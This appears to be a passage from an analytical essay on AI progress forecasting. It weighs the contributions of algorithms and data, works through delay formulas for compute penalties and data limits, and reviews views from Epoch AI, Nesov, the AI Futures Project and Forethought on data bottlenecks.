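In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the researchers behind these estimates suggests that most of the measured progress may come from better data. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, yet the two models' designs aren't so different. Over the same years, developers replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered and often synthetic text, chosen to suit the tasks that benchmarks measure. The essay credits much of this argument to researcher Beren Millidge.

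Distillation shows how much compute better data can save. DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the output of a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute. Capability has also kept improving recently while training compute has barely grown. Better data explains this more easily than larger training runs do. But the essay concedes that this explanation may not fit the measurements, because some studies exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress.

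In another attempt to separate the two, the 2024 study divided progress into learning more from each token and getting more from each parameter. Most of the progress came from learning more from each token, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed that result.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments that removed individual improvements from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain over an older design. Multiplying the gains measured one at a time would have predicted 21.7-fold, which overstates the total.

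The team then extrapolated to the compute used in 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain, out of the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 paper estimated for 2012 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the 3,360-fold gain came from two changes whose benefit grows with compute: the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, which today's language models use, and the rebalancing towards more text.

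The explained gain of 3,360-fold excludes better data selection. The team took an estimate of at most threefold for this from earlier research and left it out as too uncertain. Even at threefold, data selection would account for only about 11% of the 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, so its share for 2012 to 2023 is probably small. Including it and a 1.7-fold estimate for better ways of splitting text into tokens would raise the explained gain to about 17,000-fold, if the effects multiplied.

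Both accounts may be roughly right, since they cover different periods and use different measures. The experiments measured loss on held-out text. Better-chosen training data barely lowers that loss but does raise benchmark scores, and much of the recent spending on data is meant to improve the skills that benchmarks test.

Cleanly separating the effects of algorithms and data requires holding one fixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) isolated the effect of algorithms by training 64 models of different designs on the same text in the same order. Its method includes choosing strong data first, because models then learn more skills within the same budget. DatologyAI's tests of its own rewrites, which showed speedups of 2.7-fold and 7.7-fold, came closer to holding the model fixed and varying the data.

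Those speedups increase training efficiency without new algorithms, since a model of the same size needs proportionally less compute to train on fewer tokens. Even allowing for the company's interest in high figures, they are comparable to a year of measured progress, so data's share of progress since 2023 could easily be much larger than a tenth. None of these studies divides the gains of the past three years between data and algorithms.

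### Counting the same gain twice

Forecasters who ignore data limits often argue that developers will get around them with better filtering, synthetic text and more efficient training. That is reasonable, but they usually project effective compute with a multiplier that already includes those improvements.

Suppose the multiplier is 6 a year, the product of a threefold gain from algorithms and a twofold gain from data. Over three years it reaches 216, with algorithms contributing a factor of 27 and data a factor of 8. Suppose also that a text shortage would carry an eightfold compute penalty for someone using today's data methods.

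- The forecaster can keep the full 216 and divide by the penalty of 8, which leaves 27.
- If better data is to cancel the shortage, the forecaster can waive the penalty but has to take the data gains out of the multiplier, which again leaves 27.
- Keeping 216 and waiving the penalty uses the data gains twice, and overstates effective compute eightfold.

If training compute grows fourfold a year and the multiplier is 6, effective compute grows 24-fold a year, so an eightfold error makes the forecast date about eight months too early. The error grows with a larger data share or a larger penalty. Conversely, a forecast that uses a multiplier for algorithms alone and a penalty measured with old data methods leaves out the data gains and gives a date that is too late.

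The example wrongly treats the data gains and the penalty as independent. Stricter filtering raises the multiplier by discarding text, which also shrinks the stock and brings the shortage closer.

### The retrospective on Cotra and Davidson

Effective compute has grown far faster than Cotra and Davidson expected. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten reports that in 2025 John Crox compared their assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to more than 200-fold.

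They were close on spending and on the price of compute. They didn't account for longer training runs, but about three quarters of the error, on a logarithmic scale, came from algorithmic progress, which they put at 30% a year and Epoch AI at 200%. When Crox ran Davidson's model with Epoch's numbers, it predicted artificial general intelligence in 2030, instead of Davidson's 2043.

Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her main source found that the compute needed to match the 2012 image classifier halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than this, partly because researchers could aim directly at a narrow test but not at a transformative task. Alexander thinks she was wrong because researchers had already found most of the gains in image classification, an easy task, while the leading language models still had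 plenty of room to improve.

Better data may also explain some of the progress that Cotra missed. The image study she used kept its set of pictures fixed, so it excluded gains from better training data, while the estimates for language models include them. Her source may therefore have measured a narrower kind of progress than what came later.

The comparison doesn't track data, so it is limited as a test of her assumption that data would be available. It does show that effective compute grew about tenfold a year up to 2025 without a shortage preventing it. But effective compute is calculated with multipliers measured on past models, which had enough text, and a shortage would first show up as a lower multiplier. Crox's date of 2030 assumes that the multiplier, including whatever part of it comes from better data, stays at about 3 a year through the years when Villalobos and colleagues expect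 public text to run out.

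## How much does a forecast change if data is a separate limit?

Suppose a forecaster expects the compute for some capability to become affordable at the start of 2030, when developers will have only a tenth of the data it needs. If using ten times as much compute can make up for the shortage, the date moves to about November 2030. If only more data can make up for it, the date moves to 2054 if usable data grows by 10% a year, or to early 2032 if it triples each year.

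### The delay from a compute penalty

If effective compute grows g-fold a year, it takes t years to grow by a factor of gᵗ. Setting that equal to the penalty m gives

delay = ln m / ln g years

Compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and a common estimate for algorithmic progress is threefold, so g is about 15. The table also includes two slower rates. At g = 4.2, compute grows only as fast as it gets cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year, while algorithms keep improving threefold. At g = 2, algorithmic progress also slows to about 1.4-fold.

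| Compute penalty m | g = 15 | g = 4.2 | g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 5 weeks | 2 months | 5 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 1.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 | 2.6 years | 4.8 years | 10 years |
| 10 million | 6 years | 11 years | 23 years |

Penalties add little delay while compute grows quickly. At the fastest rate, even the ten-million-fold gap between Cotra's short and long anchors takes only six years to cross. That rate may not last. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, estimates that the largest training system of 2026 costs $22 billion to $28 billion to build. On the same trend, one would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once spending stops rising, compute growth falls from about 3.55-fold a year to 1.4-fold.

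Algorithmic progress would probably slow later than compute growth. One commenter on the essay guessed that its rate would take two or three years to halve if AI companies stopped adding compute and staff. Growth may already be somewhat below the historical rate, since Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If training runs grew at that pace and algorithms improved threefold a year, a tenfold penalty would cause a 13-month delay.

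### The delay from a fixed limit

Let k be the data the capability needs, divided by the data available when the compute becomes affordable. Let s be the yearly growth factor of usable data, counting both new data and methods that learn more from each token. If compute cannot replace data at all, then

delay = ln k / ln s years

For k = 10, the delay is 24 years if usable data grows by 10% a year, 5.7 years if it grows by 50% a year and 2.1 years if it triples each year. The 10% figure is the top of Villalobos and colleagues' range for the growth of web text, so the 24-year delay assumes that neither data efficiency nor other sources of data improve.

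Doubling spending on chips gains a developer nothing because the growth rate of compute does not appear in this formula. Compute and data grow at the same time, so the capability arrives when the later of the two is ready. If a developer has a tenth of the data it needs in early 2026 but its supply grows threefold a year, the gap closes in early 2028 and a 2030 forecast does not change. A forecaster who calculates the delay from today's shortage and adds all of it to the compute date will predict too late a date.

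### When compute can partly replace data

Economists describe inputs that partly replace each other with a production function called CES, for constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (aC^ρ + (1 − a)D^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the result of training, C is effective compute and D is usable data. The weight a lies between 0 and 1, and ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other, measured by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). An elasticity of 2 means that when data becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a developer who wants the same result as cheaply as possible uses 2% more compute per unit of data. With an elasticity of 0.5, the developer uses 0.5% more, because compute is a poor replacement for data.

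What happens when compute grows and data stays fixed depends on the sign of ρ.

- If ρ is below zero, C^ρ shrinks towards zero as C grows, and Y approaches (1 − a)^(1/ρ) × D. With a = 0.5 and ρ = −1, that is 2D. No amount of compute gets more than twice the result that balanced inputs would give with the same data.
- If ρ is above zero, C^ρ grows without limit and so does Y. With a = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, Y is always more than a quarter of C, even with no data.
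- At ρ = 0, the function becomes C^a × D^(1−a), which also has no upper limit. With a = 0.5, having a tenth of the data requires exactly ten times the compute.

The next table applies this to the 2030 example, with a = 0.5, and gives the delays in years. The target needs one unit of compute and one of data. When the compute is ready, developers have a tenth of a unit of data, and effective compute grows 15-fold a year from then on.

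| ρ | Elasticity | Data grows 10% a year | Data grows 50% a year | Data grows threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 17 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Fixed limit | 0 | 24 | 5.7 | 2.1 |

If data grows slowly, the delay is under two years at an elasticity of 0.8 and 17 years at 0.5. At 0.8, Y can reach 16 times the data, so a tenth of a unit of data is enough if the developer adds a lot of compute. At 0.5, Y can reach only twice the data, so the developer has to wait until the data has grown fivefold. Knowing that ρ is negative is therefore not enough to tell whether a shortage causes a long delay, because the forecaster also has to know how far the data falls short of the requirement.

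The experiments on repeated text give a rough idea of the shape for pretraining. With ρ = −4 and a = 0.9998, the function gives penalties of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4 for developers with 16%, 14% and 13% of the optimal amount of text. Lovelace and colleagues' law gives 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The elasticity is only 0.2, but the weight on data is so small that a shortage adds almost no penalty until about 12% of the text is left. If data grows 10% a year, a developer with a tenth of the optimal text needs two years to reach that level, and a developer with a hundredth needs 26. The match between the function and the law covers only one small dataset and one measure of loss.

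### A probability that data blocks progress

A forecaster who can't estimate k or s can instead assign a probability p that data blocks progress, and multiply each probability in the compute-based forecast by 1 − p. Suppose a forecast gives 50% by 2030, 60% by 2033 and 90% by 2050. With p = 20%, these become 40%, 48% and 72%, the median moves from 2030 to about 2034, and the probability never exceeds 80%. If p is above 50%, the forecast has no median date.

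This treats the obstacle as permanent, which is hard to defend for missing data. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky used Cotra's estimates only to say by what date it would be surprising if transformative AI had not arrived. He put the probability of transformative AI by 2060 at 50%, partly because 40 years is a long time to overcome other obstacles. For 2036 he considered anything between 10% and 50% defensible, and one of his reasons for not going higher was that 15 years might not be enough to assemble the right data and environments.

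His reasoning suggests a discount that shrinks over time. If p starts at 30% and there is a 5% chance each year that someone solves the problem, the discount is 14% after 15 years and 4% after 40.

A probability also suits problems that one breakthrough would solve. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that either models will soon learn on the job, which would make the RL environments being bought today pointless, or they won't, in which case artificial general intelligence is not imminent. Learning on the job would close most of the data gap at once, so a smooth growth rate is a poor way to model that change. If the chance of such a breakthrough is 10% a year, the median wait is about six and a half years.

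### AI systems that help to make data

AI can reduce a data shortage once, for example by rewriting existing text, or make usable data grow faster from then on. The 2.5-fold gain from rewriting in Roberts and colleagues' experiments would shorten a fixed-limit delay by almost ten years if data grows by 10% a year, but by only ten months if data triples each year. Under a compute penalty, cutting m from 10 to 4 saves four months at g = 15.

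Faster data growth shortens the delay most when compute is a poor substitute for data. Raising growth from 10% a year to threefold a year cuts the fixed-limit delay from 24 years to two, and the delay at an elasticity of 0.5 from 17 years to one and a half. At an elasticity of 2, the delay barely changes. The growth rate can also rise over time if each generation of models makes better data for the next. If it started at 10% and doubled every year, to 20%, 40% and so on, usable data would grow tenfold in about five years, compared with 24 years at a constant 10%.

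Generating data takes compute, but apparently not enough to change the forecast date much. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) reports guesses that AI companies use around 20% of their compute for it. If so, 80% is left for everything else, which is a penalty of 1.25, or a delay of about a month at g = 15.

### How soon does text run short?

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever made the best-known statement of the fixed-limit view at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. According to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, he said that pretraining as researchers know it would end because compute keeps growing but "we have but one internet". He called the data "the fossil fuel of AI". The Decoder pointed out that text, unlike oil, can be copied, and interpreted him as meaning that the knowledge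 in it cannot be copied.

In the model, Sutskever's claim is that s is close to 1, and the evidence supports this for human text. His remark that "we've run out" also requires k to be above 1, but by the Chinchilla law the largest runs of that time needed less than a tenth of the effective stock of public text. The remark could still have been true of the best text. He expected AI agents and synthetic data to come next, so he was forecasting the end of one training method, not a halt to progress.

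Epoch AI's researchers use both treatments. Villalobos and colleagues expect larger models to sustain progress for three to six years after the text runs out, which is roughly how long it takes to get the extra compute if compute grows fourfold a year. After that, they expect data to become a limit.

In Epoch AI's study of scaling to 2030, the low estimate of available data would limit training runs to 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, below the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that electric power would allow. A run at the power limit would need 1.8 times as many tokens, and if the supply of tokens grew 10% a year, it would take about six years to reach that amount. So even in Epoch's framework, a data limit could delay the largest runs by years if the low estimate is right.

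Nesov expects text to run short sooner because he assumes sparse models. For a model that uses one in 32 of its parameters on each token, he estimates that the best ratio could be 240 tokens per active parameter, 12 times the Chinchilla figure. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 or 2029 would then need 1,400 trillion tokens. He suggests that repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times "might somewhat work", but probably not well.

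Muennighoff and colleagues' formula is more encouraging. Under it, 14 passes are worth 9.8 times the distinct text, a penalty of about 1.4, which means a delay of under two months at g = 15 and six months at g = 2. But if compute then grows 2,000-fold by 2050, as Nesov projects, the optimal token count rises about 45-fold to 63,000 trillion, while 100 trillion tokens growing by 10% a year reach only about 800 trillion. The optimal count would be nearly 80 times the available text, and under the same formula repetition can never be worth more than about 16 times the distinct text. Nesov's numbers therefore support a small penalty around 2028 and a separate limit some time in the following decades.

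The formula comes from much smaller datasets, and one commenter on Nesov's essay doubted that it holds for larger ones. A dataset of tens of trillions of tokens may already present the same ideas many times in different words. For instance, descriptions of 10,000 churches may teach a model little more about what buildings are for than descriptions of a few. Repeating such a dataset would then help less, which the commenter thought would be easy to test. Nesov replied that scaling laws already include these diminishing returns, and another commenter added that more text keeps helping with things that appear only once in hundreds of billions of tokens.

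Nesov also doubts that RL offers a way around the text shortage. RL may mostly draw out abilities that a model already gained in pretraining, in which case scarce text limits the results of RL too. He expected this question to be mostly resolved by 2028.

### Skills that nobody has recorded

Other supporters of a separate limit worry less about text in general than about records of long, skilled work. *Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years*, a 2025 reply to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, says that an AI must learn to carry out a six-month project from complete records of such projects, including the drafts, failed experiments and feedback. Almost no such records are public. The reply argues that there is no more reason to expect a model trained on samples of a few thousand tokens to handle a million tokens than to expect one trained on three-word phrases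 to write paragraphs. It expects a delay of a few years to several decades.

The exponential formula fits this case poorly, because a fixed staff produces records at a constant rate. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI companies pay 20,000 people to record themselves working on long tasks. If each completes two six-month projects a year, they produce 40,000 records a year. At that rate, 100,000 records take two and a half years and a million take 25. That spread is about as wide as the essay's range, and nobody has measured how many records are needed. Hiring more people shortens the wait, but not below the six months that one project takes.

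In 2026, Transformer quoted Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who gave similar reasons. He thinks much of what AI research requires is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has run. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he says, developers would need months of recordings to begin, and their first attempt at using them would fail. Small delays like these could stretch the transition by several years.

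Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds RL environments for leading developers, says the scarce resource is experts. Environments that train models to resist attacks need experienced attackers to design them, and only a limited number are available to hire. He warns that growing too fast produces "slop". Patel expects developers to need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert demonstrations in every field.

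In the model, McIntyre's point puts a ceiling on s that more spending raises only slowly. Reed's point adds a fixed waiting time that remains however fast growth is. Neither gives a value for k, and their opponents disagree with them about k. A person learns to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. If a model could learn as efficiently as a person, the existing records might be enough.

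### Data during a software intelligence explosion

The AI Futures Project's model behaves much as if the compute penalty stayed at 1. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says the model implicitly assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, puts his median for full automation of coding at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, mainly to allow for unknown flaws in the model and for data bottlenecks. He guesses that modelling data would lengthen the forecast "a bit", at least if synthetic data is hard to rely on.

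Even if the whole delay of about a year and a half came from data, the size of the shortage it represents would depend on whether compute can replace data. If it can, the delay corresponds to a 58-fold compute penalty at g = 15, which looks generous. If it can't, and data grows by 10% a year, the delay corresponds to a data shortage of only 15%.

Daniel Kokotajlo, his colleague, sees two plausible weaknesses in current methods, data efficiency and learning on the job. He thinks companies might automate AI research without fixing either, by training on far more varied RL environments and on the experience of every deployed copy. He moved his own median one year later, mostly out of general caution. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Its forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible,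 so they presumably leave out delays from companies refusing to share their data.

The most detailed case against a lasting limit is *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without many more chips. Forethought argues that this process needs no growing supply of text, because better software gets the same ability from less compute and less data. In the model, g and s would then rise together. If AI researchers made learning ten times as efficient each year, a tenfold data shortage would close in one year, whether it was a penalty or a limit.

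This depends on how much of software progress reduces the need for data. Forethought says it is unclear how much the data efficiency of training language models from scratch has improved. Its optimism rests more on the human brain, which shows that efficient learning is possible, and on current models' ability to learn from examples in their prompts.

Forethought expects two slowdowns. Companies now improve their data partly by drawing on human experts and on software that people built, but once AI exceeds the best humans, it will have to create better data from scratch. Models will also have to learn new techniques without the millions of human-written explanations that they had for the old ones. Forethought argues that these handicaps lengthen every step by about the same proportion, perhaps 50%, so if the steps were getting shorter, they would continue to do so. Forethought would be surprised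 if data more than doubled the length of the process.

The arithmetic works if the handicap stays constant. If the first step takes 6 months and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before, the whole series takes 20 months, and a constant handicap that makes every step 50% longer brings it to 30. But if the handicap itself grew by half at each step, each step would take 1.05 times as long as the previous one and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant handicap, but no measurements. It is also uncertain whether steps would get shorter even without a data problem. When the AI Futures Project considered only improvements in AI's research judgement, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last in its median case.

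Forethought is less confident about the period before AI can do its own research. It says data might cause significant delays in this period if RL keeps generalising poorly, since companies would then have to build data for most research tasks. AI also contributes least to making data in this period, so s is likely to be lowest then. A separate limit could therefore postpone the start of an intelligence explosion by years, even if Forethought is right about what follows.

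For the rest of the economy, Forethought calculates that 1,000 people in each job could record 300 years of experience in four months. It guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. Many companies would first have to hand over data they now refuse to share. Forethought suggests exclusive agreements under which an AI trained on a firm's records works only for that firm. The calculation counts total years of experience, but four months of recording would contain no complete example of a six-month task.

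Tom Davidson, now at Forethought, told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way". Transformer describes optimists who expect AI to transform the world within months of automating its own research, and sceptics who expect this to take perhaps five years, perhaps 20 or more. When AI needs ten times as much usable data as exists and more compute can't make up the shortfall, the delay is 20 years if usable data grows by about 12% a year, five years if it grows by about 58% a year, and less than a year only if it grows more than tenfold a year.
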